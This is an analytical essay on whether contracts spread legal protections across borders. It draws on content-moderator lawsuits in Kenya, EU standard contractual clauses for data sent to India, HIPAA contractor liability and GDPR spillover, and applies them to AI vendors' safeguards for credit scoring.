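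In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had paid Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover other costs, such as buildings and supervisors. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that there would be a limit on how much explicit material they saw. Workers told TIME that the counselling was rare and did not help enough.

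OpenAI's account and the workers' account could both be true. A client can receive sincere assurances about counselling from its supplier and never learn how many sessions took place. Nobody has published a client's audit of that project, so it is unclear whether OpenAI checked. Meta, which owns Facebook, told TIME in 2022 that it required its partners to provide industry-leading pay and support and regularly had independent auditors check them. If those audits took place, the auditors either missed the conditions that the moderators later described in court or did not get them changed.

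Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in 2022 over working conditions and what he called union-busting. In 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued Meta, Sama and a second contractor, Majorel, after losing their jobs. Meta argued that it did not employ them and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases against Meta could go ahead. That December, news organisations reported that a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, in medical assessments filed with the court. These moderators were all suing, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common the disorder was among moderators in general, but it is a very large number for a wellness programme to have missed.

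The moderators got this far by relying on Kenyan employment law, the Kenyan constitution, journalists, lawyers and their own willingness to speak, rather than on Meta's supplier standards. This fits what Toffel and colleagues found about factories, where clients' codes worked best in countries with protective labour law and a free press. It also shows how a client can benefit from hiring through a supplier, since Meta could set standards for the moderators' work and then argue, when they sued, that they worked for somebody else.

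There is also little sign that either client threatened to take its business away over the workers' conditions. Sama itself ended its work for OpenAI, months early, after a dispute about a separate project that involved collecting illegal images. It stopped all content moderation in 2023, and the work moved to Majorel. The moderators lost their jobs, so a client that threatens to leave, as Gap did, should also consider what would happen to the workers if it left.

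### How to test a clause on human review

Clients could answer much of this question for AI by copying the Alliance. Suppose a group of insurers uses 80 outsourcing firms whose contracts already require a person to review every AI recommendation. The insurers pick 40 firms at random and start enforcing the clause there, requiring monthly evidence of reviewers' hours and making unannounced checks. The other 40 carry on as usual for a year.

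To measure the result, the insurers would add 50 invented claims to each firm's normal work, all with an obvious mistake in the AI's recommendation, and count how many mistakes the reviewers catch. This is better than auditing the files, because a reviewer who approves every claim after 42 seconds will have perfect records and catch almost nothing. The invented claims have to look real, and the firms must not know which they are. Since the claimants don't exist, nobody loses money if a reviewer misses a mistake.

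If firms' true catch rates typically differ by about 15 percentage points and reviewers catch about half the mistakes at the start, a trial of this size could reliably detect an improvement of about ten points. With only 20 firms, the improvement would have to be about 21 points. Adding firms would help much more than planting more claims at each firm, so insurers would need to run the trial together.

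The insurers could also tell a random half of the 40 firms that they would lose the contract after a second bad result, and give the other half only advice. This would repeat the comparison at Gap with both groups under the same scoring system in the same year. With 20 firms in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 15 points. The insurers should then stop checking for six months before planting another 50 claims, because a firm that added reviewers for the trial may have moved them to other work by then.

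## What happened when data protection was spread by contract

Long before its contracts mentioned AI, the company in Pune would have had to promise the German insurer that it would protect claimants' personal data. European law lets firms send such data freely only to places whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) listed 15 such places in May 2025, and India was not among them. A European firm that sends data to India therefore usually relies on a contract.

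For more than twenty years, firms have used contracts to extend data protection duties to companies that the law does not reach. This is the longest record of firms spreading legal duties by contract, though it concerns personal data rather than AI.

### What the insurer and its supplier sign

The European Commission adopted its first standard contractual clauses for data exports in 2001, and the current version is in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). The two firms choose the set of clauses that fits their relationship and fill in the annexes, but they may not weaken the wording. So the Pune company can't bargain away parts of these clauses the way a vendor can with the EU's voluntary clauses for AI.

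The insurer is the data exporter and the Pune company is the data importer. In an annex, they describe whose data they will transfer, for what purpose and for how long, and list security measures such as encryption. A carelessly completed annex weakens these clauses too. The importer may use the data only on the exporter's documented instructions. It must report a breach without undue delay, and return or delete the data when the work ends.

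A German claimant can enforce many of these terms even though she never signed them. If the Pune company leaks her medical file, she can complain to a regulator or sue either company in a German court, and both may owe her compensation. The rejected borrower in the earlier example has no such right, and Indian contract law generally doesn't let outsiders enforce a contract. The clauses avoid that problem by requiring the parties to choose the law of an EU country that lets outsiders do so. But the German claimant can't enforce the audit clause, so she can't use it to make the insurer check on its supplier.

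The Pune company needs the insurer's written authorisation to have a firm in Manila handle some of the files. It must also bind the Manila firm to essentially the same duties, and it remains responsible if that firm fails. This is the flow-down clause that RBI's draft guidance on models left out. IAPP's *Standardizing data-processing agreements globally* notes that an importer who signs the clauses promises that it has matching agreements with its own vendors.

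The insurer may audit the Pune company at reasonable intervals, or whenever it sees signs of non-compliance, and may inspect the premises. It may consider the company's certificates when deciding whether to audit, so an insurer short of time can still accept a certificate instead. The Pune company also agrees to answer questions from the insurer's data protection regulator and submit to that regulator's audits.

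The last step came from a court case over Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could get at it. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, had complained about the transfers, and in July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, now known as Schrems II. As Fieldfisher's *The results are in* (2020) explains, the court struck down Privacy Shield, a separate arrangement for sending data to America. It upheld the standard clauses, but because a contract between two companies does not bind a government, exporters can rely on them only if they assess the destination country's laws and add further protection where needed.

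Under the current clauses, the insurer and the Pune company must therefore both state that they have no reason to believe Indian law or practice will stop the company from keeping its promises. They must write down how they reached that view and show it to the regulator on request. If the law changes, the Pune company must tell the insurer, which must suspend the transfer if it can't protect the data.

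The Commission also set a deadline of 27 December 2022, when contracts on the older clauses stopped counting as a safeguard. A European exporter that let an old contract renew past that date would lose its legal basis for sending the data, whereas American banks could let old contracts renew automatically for years without the terms their supervisor wanted.

### How many firms use the clauses

Surveys by industry bodies find that most companies sending data outside Europe use standard contractual clauses. DIGITALEUROPE's *Schrems 2 data transfers survey* (2020) covered almost 300 businesses, of which 85% used the clauses and 9% sent no data outside Europe, so about 93% of the exporters used them. In Germany the figure is 80%, according to heise online's *Bitkom study*, which also reports that 24% of companies sending data outside the EU sent some to India.

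A survey of British businesses of all sizes found a much lower figure. *Phase 2 Evaluation of the implementation of IDTAs* (Sood and Fitzell, 2025), written for the British government, reports that 25% of businesses sharing personal data internationally said they used standard clauses in 2024. The margin of error runs from 14% to 35%. Another 49% said they used none of the legal tools the survey listed.

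The two results are compatible if industry surveys mostly reach larger companies with privacy staff. Some of the 49% may also have sent data only to countries with adequate protection, without knowing that this counted as a legal tool. Other companies mistakenly told the researchers that they used a particular tool.

Among large firms, then, these clauses get signed more reliably than the continuity terms American banks were supposed to obtain, probably because the exporter may be breaking the law without them and the importer knows it. A bank that asks an AI vendor for an audit right because of supervisory guidance has a weaker argument than the exporter does.

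### Whether anyone checks

For a long time, the authorities knew little about what happened after firms signed the clauses. The Commission's staff reviewed the clauses in 2006 and found that member states had "very little information" on their use, apparently because of insufficient controls. Pinsent Masons' *Standard clauses for data transfers are underused, says report* adds that the staff knew of no major incidents. That isn't very reassuring, because several countries, including France and Italy, had sent in no information.

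Sood and Fitzell's interviews with 15 British businesses give a better idea of what firms do with the clauses. Some data protection officers called the clauses "legal fiction" or lip service. A large events company took more than a year to add a British addendum to every contract, and some vendors never confirmed the change. Its compliance team then had to record the missing confirmations in case the regulator accused it of failing to monitor compliance.

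Commercial pressure also discouraged checking. Some officers said their businesses would accept the risk if a supplier ignored the addendum, because they didn't want a reputation for being difficult. One doubted that a business would ever drop a supplier it had already chosen because of a bad risk assessment. Several thought the British regulator was unlikely to fine anyone over transfers.

But the paperwork did change what some organizations did. An IT director in energy and life sciences said that transfer assessments had shown where the company needed to improve its procedures, for example by making sure that every external system required a second proof of identity at login. An officer at a charity with very sensitive records said that the assessments affected its decisions. Both organizations had someone whose job was to act on the results.

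Small firms mostly did what larger clients told them and assumed that the client had checked. One sole trader realised during the interview that they were emailing people's medical details and keeping them indefinitely. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers also looked for businesses that had heard of transfer tools, so the average firm probably knows less.

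Exporters did not rush to stop risky transfers after Schrems II either. In a survey by the law firm Fieldfisher, more than half of firms intended to continue sending data to the United States. This could be lawful if a firm added safeguards. But Computer Weekly's *Over half of firms intend to continue US data transfers* reported that Phil Lee, the partner who ran the survey, saw a huge disparity between how courts think the law should work and how companies operate.

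The most detailed public case is TikTok's. The company kept European users' data on servers in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could open it remotely. It had signed the standard clauses and added further protections. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined it €530 million. Of that, €485 million was for the transfers, because TikTok had failed to verify that the clauses and added protections worked. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws on terrorism and espionage that differ materially from European standards, but it maintained that those laws did not apply to remote access.

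TikTok also told the regulator throughout the inquiry that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there two months earlier. The staff in China worked for TikTok's corporate group, so the company could learn the facts much more easily than a German insurer could from an independent supplier in Pune.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, reported that Ireland's High Court upheld the finding and the fine in June 2026 but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending the transfers, which TikTok could continue in the meantime. The same regulator had fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States under the standard clauses. Both cases concerned foreign governments' access to data, so they are little evidence of how carefully an ordinary outsourcing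 firm handles its clients' files. But they show that two of the world's richest companies signed the clauses without meeting the conditions attached to them.

### India's outsourcers before the data protection act

India was a major destination for European data before it had a general privacy statute. Records that the European Commission (2013) released to the researcher W Kuan Hon list 29 notified transfers to India, second only to the United States, with 246. Only ten member states appear in the records, so the true numbers must have been far higher.

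Indian law required fairly little of outsourcing firms. From 2009 a company could owe compensation if it was negligent in protecting sensitive personal data, and rules issued in 2011 added duties such as obtaining consent. The government then clarified that the consent rules did not apply to companies handling data under contract for someone else. If the Pune company gave the insurer's claimants more than basic data security, the contract was probably the main reason.

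Foreign clients had good reason to worry. In April 2005 Indian police arrested former workers from a call centre in Pune over the theft of roughly $350,000 from Citibank's American customers. The workers had persuaded customers to reveal their PINs. Two months later The Sun, a British newspaper, reported that one of its journalists had bought the bank details of 1,000 British customers from a man in Delhi for £4.25 each.

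Indian exporters had a shared interest in one another's security because a scandal at one firm could frighten clients away from all of them. In 2008 their trade association, NASSCOM, founded the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) as a self-regulatory body. DSCI published security and privacy frameworks and ran training, and it could tell foreign clients that the industry had standards. But it had no statutory power to enter a company's offices or fine it, and a large client could put more pressure on a company by threatening to move its work.

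Some of what the clients wanted did become daily practice. Many Indian call centres searched staff at the door, banned phones, pens and paper from the floor, and disabled the ports through which workers could copy files. These measures cost money and annoyed employees, and Indian law did not specify them. But the workers in Pune, unable to carry notes out of the building, reportedly memorised the account details and used them elsewhere.

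The incidents can't show whether data was generally safe in India, because the newspapers covered only the failures. Clients' audits would be better evidence, but firms seldom publish them. HCLTech, one of India's largest outsourcers, publishes a copy of the European Commission's *Standard Contractual Clauses* (2021). This suggests signing them has become routine, but a researcher would need HCLTech's access logs and breach records to learn whether its staff follow them.

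India also shows that it is wasteful for every buyer to check separately. One data protection officer told Sood and Fitzell that many British businesses were doing the same risk assessment for the same kinds of work in India, and that the regulator could have done some of it once for all of them. The 200 small lenders that each validate the same credit tool would have the same complaint.

The contracts will still matter after India's 2023 data protection act takes full effect, because the act exempts outsourcing firms from most of its duties when they process foreigners' data for a foreign client.

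### American hospitals and their contractors

American health privacy comes closer to an experiment, because the same kind of contractor was first bound only by contract and later by law as well. From April 2003, most hospitals, doctors and health insurers had to follow privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). They had to sign agreements with their contractors, such as billing and transcription companies, setting out how the contractors could use patients' records and what safeguards they had to apply. The regulator had no direct authority over the contractors.

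The hospital did not have to monitor whether the contractor followed the agreement, but it had to act if it learned of a pattern of serious violations. In 2003 a transcriber in Pakistan threatened to disclose American patients' records unless she was paid. The medical centre responsible for the records had not known how far its local transcription company had passed the work on.

*Domestic and Offshore Outsourcing of Personal Information in Medicare, Medicaid, and TRICARE* (2006) reports a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO asked the companies and state agencies that run America's main public health insurance schemes whether they knew where their three largest vendors sent patients' data. It also asked about safeguards that privacy experts recommend, such as checking a vendor's practices before hiring it and monitoring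 it afterwards.

| Who answered | Didn't know if vendors passed data on | Used all the recommended safeguards | Had a privacy breach in the past two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers in Medicare Advantage | 57% | 27% | 47% |
| Contractors for traditional Medicare | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| State Medicaid agencies | 26% | 51% | 44% |
| Contractors for TRICARE, the military scheme | 20% | 60% | 38% |

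About three years after the privacy rules took effect, most of the private insurers therefore could not say where their patients' records had gone. GAO did not collect data on the number or severity of the breaches, so one misdirected letter counts the same as a stolen database in its results.

The military scheme has the best figures in every column. It was also the only one that required monthly breach reports and followed up on repeated lapses, which fits the view that supervision improves compliance. But only 11 contractors worked for it. Eight answered, and about five of those outsourced any of this work, so the 60% that used every safeguard were probably three companies.

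Before the HITECH Act of 2009, contractors that handled patients' information answered only to their clients under their agreements, as the National Law Review (2014) explains. The Act made them directly liable, so the regulator could fine them itself. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors* (2013) describes the aim as making contractors more accountable for how they use, disclose and secure that information.

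The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the change into its rules in January 2013. *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) gives the purpose as strengthening privacy and security protection for people's health information. HHS also extended the duties to subcontractors so that protection would not lapse when a contractor handed work to someone else. Firms had until 23 September 2013 to comply with most of these requirements, according to Inside Privacy's *New HIPAA Requirements for Business Associates and Their Subcontractors*.

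The new power had some effect on enforcement. In 2016 a Catholic care organisation in Philadelphia became the first contractor to settle with HHS under these rules. It paid $650,000 after someone stole an unencrypted work phone with data on 412 nursing home residents. HHS found that the organisation had never properly assessed its security risks. Under the old system, only the nursing homes could have held it to account.

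Contractors' breaches before and after the change are hard to compare because the rules on reporting breaches changed as well. According to Mintz's *The New HIPAA Omnibus Rule & Your Liability* (2018), HHS issued its first breach notification rule in August 2009, so the federal reports do not go back to the years covered by GAO's survey. Until 2013, a firm did not have to report a breach if it judged that there was no significant risk of harm. After that, it had to report the breach unless it could show a low probability that the data had been compromised.

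Suppose contractors had 100 breaches a year and reported 40. Under the new law they are more careful and have only 80, but the stricter reporting test makes them disclose 60. Reported breaches have risen by half while actual breaches have fallen by a fifth. Hacking also grew over the same years, and hospitals moved from paper to electronic records. The definition of a contractor widened too, and according to the National Law Review it would probably cover a lender with access to patient information in a hospital's unpaid bills.

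Researchers could partly get around this by using hospitals as a comparison group, since the privacy rules already applied to them and they faced much the same hackers. If contractors' breaches fell relative to hospitals' after September 2013, direct liability would be a likely cause. The test would still miss improvements that contractors made as soon as Congress passed the law in 2009, and its results would be skewed if contractors began reporting breaches more honestly and hospitals did not.

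Audits avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a firm reporting its own failures. HHS audited 41 contractors in 2016 and 2017 and judged that only 17% were substantially meeting their duty to analyse security risks. Their clients, the hospitals, insurers and others that the law had always covered, did about as poorly, at 14%. HHS's earlier round of audits had left contractors out, so the figures can't show whether contractors had improved.

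Even the largest contractors can miss basic precautions. In 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Change Healthcare, which processes claims for much of the American health system. The system they entered did not require a second proof of identity. The attack exposed the data of about 190 million people, more than a decade after contractors became directly liable. Direct liability allows a regulator to punish a firm after a breach, but firms also need to expect inspections before one happens.

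### Data that stays put and models that change

Most data clauses govern how people handle files, and a computer can record much of that. When an employee in Pune opens a claimant's record, the system can log who opened it, when, and where they sent it, and an auditor can compare the log with the contract. TikTok's mistake about where it stored its data shows that such checks can fail, but the data had a definite location that somebody eventually found.

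A clause on fair lending governs how a model behaves. Access logs can't show that behavior, and any update can change it. A developer can follow every rule on handling an applicant's bank statements and still supply a model that misreads them.

This means AI clauses take more work to check. Suppose an assessment of Indian privacy law takes an exporter five working days and remains valid for three years. A bias test that also takes five days covers only the version of the tool tested. If the vendor releases an update every month, testing every version would take the lender 180 working days over the same three years. The lender can reduce this a great deal by automating the test on its past loans, but somebody still has to read the results and decide how to respond.

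AI buyers have one advantage over data exporters. A lender can rerun an AI tool it buys, but an insurer in Germany that sends data to Pune can't tell whether someone there has photographed a screen.

Some AI duties also resemble data protection duties. A vendor can log which version of the model produced each score, when it told the lender about an update, and who approved a decision. Contracts should spread these duties about as well as they have spread data protection, which is fairly well when the supplier has someone responsible for them and the client asks to see the records.

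The duty to suspend may be the most useful part of the data clauses to copy into contracts covering a model's behaviour. It requires an exporter to stop sending data if the importer can no longer comply. Similarly, a lender's contract could let the lender stay on the old version of a credit tool until the new one passes the lender's test. But the vendor can promise this only if the developer of the foundation model keeps the old model running.

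## Whether protections reach people outside the contract

The German insurer's contract may require the Pune company to keep phones off the floor where its staff handle claims. If the same staff also handle an Indian insurer's claims, Indian patients get that protection too, but not the German claimant's right to sue over a leak. People in countries with thin law can therefore receive part of a protection that somebody else bargained for.

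The best evidence on this comes from web privacy, not AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It doesn't cover an American company's dealings with Americans. If companies started treating Americans better when it took effect, that is probably the kind of spillover Bradford's theory predicts.

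### What Americans got

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for the GDPR and applied the new versions worldwide. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* examined whether other companies did the same, using weekly copies of 693 websites' privacy policies from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were popular with Americans and run from outside the EU. Half of them had at least 10% new text in their policies by July 2018, compared with 6% over a similar period the previous winter. But only 18% changed their policies as much as Google and Facebook did.

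The new text often gave Americans no added protection. Frankenreiter had 150 of these policies read by hand for nine things the GDPR requires, such as a right to have data erased, and scored each policy separately for European and American users. By October 2018, 52 sites (35%) promised Europeans most of the nine, but only 10 (7%) promised Americans the same.

Amazon changed the policies on its British and German sites but not on its American one. Pinterest showed everyone the same page, but offered rights such as erasure only to users in Europe. Companies could also withdraw a protection. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask for their data to be erased, but the January 2019 version offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

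*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found more spillover. In its sample, 75% of firms used the same privacy policy for their American and European sites. According to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two law professors, the sample had 177 firms, many of which had added European protections to their American policies, such as telling users about a security breach.

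These results conflict less than they seem. A company like Pinterest would count towards the 75% because its text is identical everywhere, but it would fail Frankenreiter's test for Americans. Davis also told NYU Law that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR, and that compliance isn't perfect in Europe either.

The disagreement about causes is harder to resolve. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think their findings fit the usual explanation, that it is expensive for a firm to run two standards. If so, small websites should be the most likely to treat everyone alike, because they gain the least from building a second system. But among the 70 sites in Frankenreiter's sample that strengthened their policies, those with more visitors were more likely to give Americans the same rights as Europeans. Large companies may care more about their reputation or have more lawyers. Sites with a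 larger share of European visitors were also more likely to extend the same rights to Americans, which does fit the cost explanation.

Having an office in the EU was the strongest predictor of spillover among the 177 firms. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff convince their American colleagues that the rules matter. If that also holds for AI, a Bengaluru vendor with staff in Frankfurt should extend more protections to its Indian customers than one that only emails documents to a German client.

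Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, tested what companies did when people relied on the promises in their policies. They had volunteers in Canada and the EU ask 35 multinational airlines and social media companies for the personal data held on them around the time the GDPR took effect, and compared the replies with those in studies from 2013. The companies complied better with Canadians' requests than before, although Canada's federal law had not changed. Mahieu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the EU's willingness to enforce its rules.

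Other things also changed between 2013 and 2018, and airlines and social networks deal with the public more than most firms do. More importantly, Canadians already had a legal right to see their data. European pressure seems to have made companies better at respecting that right, but a company could ignore the same request from someone who had no such right.

### What websites do when nobody is reading the policy

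Many websites connect a visitor's browser to outside companies, such as advertising networks, which can record the visit. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked these connections on 110,706 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after. They grouped the sites by owner and audience location and estimated the immediate change in each group.

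| Website | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU, with an EU audience | Yes | –7.6% | –10.4% |
| In the EU, with an audience elsewhere | Yes | –4.9% | –6.5% |
| Outside the EU, with an EU audience | Yes | –4.5% | –7.0% |
| Outside the EU, with an audience elsewhere | No | –2.2% | –3.1% |

The sites in the last row had no duty to change anything, but the number of outside domains they contacted still fell by 2.2%. Each site contacted about 15, so this means roughly one domain fewer for every three sites. By November 2018 these sites were contacting far more outside domains than before the GDPR, and the number of domains that set cookies had also returned to its old level by the autumn. Peukert and colleagues had no group of websites that the GDPR could not affect, so they can't be sure that it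 caused the temporary fall, although the timing makes other causes unlikely.

Most of the change came from less popular websites, whereas in Frankenreiter's sample it was the larger sites that extended rights to Americans. This may be because small sites rely on ready-made tools and change when the toolmakers change them, while large sites have engineers who can decide what each visitor gets.

Recent measurements suggest that websites now routinely decide whether to extend privacy protections to people outside the law's reach. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same popular sites from ten countries. On the 420 sites that loaded everywhere, they found an average of 4.8 tracker connections when visiting from Germany and Spain and 9.7 from the other eight countries, which included India. Of these sites, 119 (28%) showed a cookie banner in all ten countries,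 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only to visitors in Germany and Spain. The researchers conclude that European law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for Europeans.

A site that shows its banner to everyone may still not protect everyone. On a sample of 36 sites, Yu and colleagues compared visitors who accepted the banner with visitors who ignored it. Ignoring it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in California, where companies may track people who haven't objected.

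*RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) compared visits to 743 sites from eight locations, including Mumbai, and found that tracking depended more on where the visitor seemed to be than on where the site was hosted. Before a visitor clicked anything, sites with banners contacted an average of 9.3 tracking domains from France and 48.5 from Ohio. Accepting cookies raised those figures to 33.9 and 56.2. European visitors therefore start with more protection but lose much of it when they accept cookies.

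These findings can all be true because they measure things that cost companies very different amounts. Suppose a website has 10 million users outside Europe and earns $2 a year from tracking each of them. Turning the trackers off for them would cost $20 million a year, and software that checks where a visitor is might cost $100,000, so the site will keep tracking them. Copying the European wording into those users' privacy policy costs almost nothing. Giving them a right to erasure costs an amount in between, since the company spends money whenever somebody uses it.

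Frankenreiter accepts that reading policies can't detect the technical changes that Peukert and colleagues found. But counting connections can't show whether a company would delete an American's data if asked.

### When a contract norm becomes law

Contracts could also help outsiders indirectly if legislators later write the same terms into law for everyone, as Congress did with terms from American hospitals' agreements with their contractors.

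General privacy statutes have spread. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who counts them, found 120 countries with a data privacy law in early 2017 and 162 in early 2023. European trade is part of the reason. Mahieu and colleagues cite research showing that when Canada drafted its federal statute, a key concern was to count as adequate for European data transfers. But Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, questions whether the EU's market power alone explains the spread. Countries may also copy a European law because it is the most complete model available, or because their own voters want one.

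The method Berliner and Prakash used for ISO 14001 would be a better test than a count of statutes, which can't separate these causes. Researchers would score each country on how much of its data-processing work goes to EU clients, then check whether countries with higher scores passed laws sooner, allowing for income and type of government.

India would fit poorly with the prediction that a high score brings an early law. Its outsourcing firms worked under European contracts for two decades before Parliament passed a general privacy statute in 2023. The main push for the statute came from a domestic dispute over the government's biometric identity scheme, which led the Supreme Court to rule in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right. The government introduced a first bill in 2019 and withdrew it in 2022. It published the rules under the 2023 act in November 2025 and gave firms 18 months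 to meet most of the duties.

Contract practice probably helped produce the 2009 duty to compensate people for careless handling of sensitive data, an earlier and narrower rule that reassured foreign clients after the call-centre thefts. It seems to have made little difference to the general statute, or to have delayed it somewhat. Exporters could already sell to Europe by signing the standard clauses, so they had no urgent need for a law that also protected Indians. Their exemption for foreigners' data suggests that they wanted to keep the contracts and avoid a second set of duties. This is an inference from the order of events, since nobody can observe an India without the contracts.

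Davis sees the same two possibilities for the United States. Companies that already follow European rules could make a federal privacy law easier to pass, or they could take "some of the wind out of the sails" of reformers. Indian ministers planning an AI law may hear both arguments from vendors that already meet a German bank's terms.

A local law can still add a lot where there has already been much spillover from foreign law. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) examined privacy policies around a 2023 revision of Swiss privacy law and found that compliance increased. Swiss companies had by then done business alongside countries covered by the GDPR for five years, so if spillover were enough, the revision should have had little left to improve.

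But a statute can be ignored as easily as a contract. South Korea requires consent before tracking, much as the EU does. Yu and colleagues found that 76% of the sites popular there connected to at least one tracker, and under 2% showed a cookie banner.

### Which AI safeguards travel with the model

Whether an AI safeguard reaches people outside the contract depends largely on whether it is part of the model or part of a customer's account. In the earlier example, Indian applicants got the German bank's corrected model but not its human review.

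| Safeguard | Where it sits | What other customers get without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that removes a fault | The model's weights | The corrected model, if they use the same version |
| Safety testing before release | One version of the model | Repairs to the faults that the tests found |
| Filters on questions and answers | Software around the model | Whatever the vendor sets as the default for them |
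| Logs of each decision | The customer's account | Logs only if the vendor keeps them for everyone |
| Human review of refusals | The customer's own staff | Nothing |
| Appeals and notice of incidents | A contract or a law | Nothing |

Testing protects people outside the contract less than the table suggests. If a developer finds that its model will help someone make a weapon and trains it to refuse, the change protects people in Lagos as much as people in Berlin. But a bias test on German loan files may do little for a borrower in Pune. The developer can also keep selling an older, cheaper version in poorer countries, where people would then not benefit from the retraining either.

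Filters are the closest thing in AI to a cookie banner, because the vendor can turn them on or off by location. In January 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, X announced two restrictions. It stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and said this applied to all users. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in such clothes, but only in countries where this is illegal. A woman in a country without such a law therefore got only the first protection.

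Facebook had done something similar with an earlier kind of AI. In 2018 it said it would use facial recognition only if people turned it on. In the EU users did have to turn it on, but for many Americans it was already on, according to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites. These two cases show that a company can vary the safeguards on an AI product by country, but both come from one industry and don't show how often vendors of business software do the same.

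Small customers may at least get the same wording as large ones. In *Contracting for Personal Data*, Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that cloud computing firms' privacy policies treated ordinary consumers the same as more sophisticated customers. An AI vendor that promises notice of model changes in its standard terms would likewise promise it to every lender.

### Who gets nothing in India

Suppose 10,000 creditworthy women apply for loans in India in a year, and every lender's scoring tool wrongly refuses 20% of the women it scores, or 2,000 in all. Lenders that use the Bengaluru vendor's tool receive 6,000 of the applications. If a German bank makes the vendor correct its shared model, and the correction works as well on Indian borrowers as on German ones, wrong refusals at those lenders fall by half, from 1,200 to 600.

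Another 2,500 women apply to licensed lenders whose vendors sell only in India. Foreign clients have no influence there, but RBI's guidance might lead to a similar correction, which would cut wrong refusals from 500 to 250. The last 1,500 apply to unlicensed lenders that use their own tools and still wrongly refuse 300 of them.

An unlicensed lender's customers could benefit incidentally if its app runs on the same foundation model that other lenders use. When a developer teaches its model to read irregular deposits correctly, the model improves for everyone who uses it. But the app will have no loan officer checking refusals and no useful complaints procedure. The worst thing about such apps is often how they collect debts, which a better scoring model wouldn't change.

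Outside finance, more people depend on luck for protection. For example, when a purely domestic vendor's software screens a job applicant in Nagpur, the applicant can only hope that the vendor built it on a well-tested foundation model.

Companies can also reduce the number of outsiders who benefit. The GDPR covers a company based in the EU even when its users live elsewhere. Before it took effect, Facebook moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one. Some commentators thought the main purpose was to keep those users' complaints away from European regulators. An AI vendor could do the same by serving Indian customers through a company in Singapore.

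### A test for AI products

The method that Yu and colleagues used on websites would work for AI with small changes. Researchers would open ordinary business accounts with the same vendor in Frankfurt, Mumbai and Lagos, and submit the same 2,000 invented loan applications from each on the same day. They would submit each application twice to measure how much the scores vary by chance. If the scores differ between countries by more than that, the vendor is not giving everyone the same model or settings. The researchers should also record which safeguards are on by default in each account, such as logs, filters and advance notice of new versions.

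To find out whether European rules cause any improvement, researchers would have to start before December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for credit scoring begin. They could then compare the Indian accounts of vendors that have European customers with those of vendors that have none. Peukert and colleagues lacked such a comparison group because the GDPR could apply to almost any website. The second group would be imperfect because a domestic vendor may use a foundation model whose developer sells in Europe. The researchers would therefore need to record which model each product runs on.

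They should also keep measuring for at least two years. A study that ended in July 2018 would have found less tracking on websites outside the EU but missed its return a few months later.
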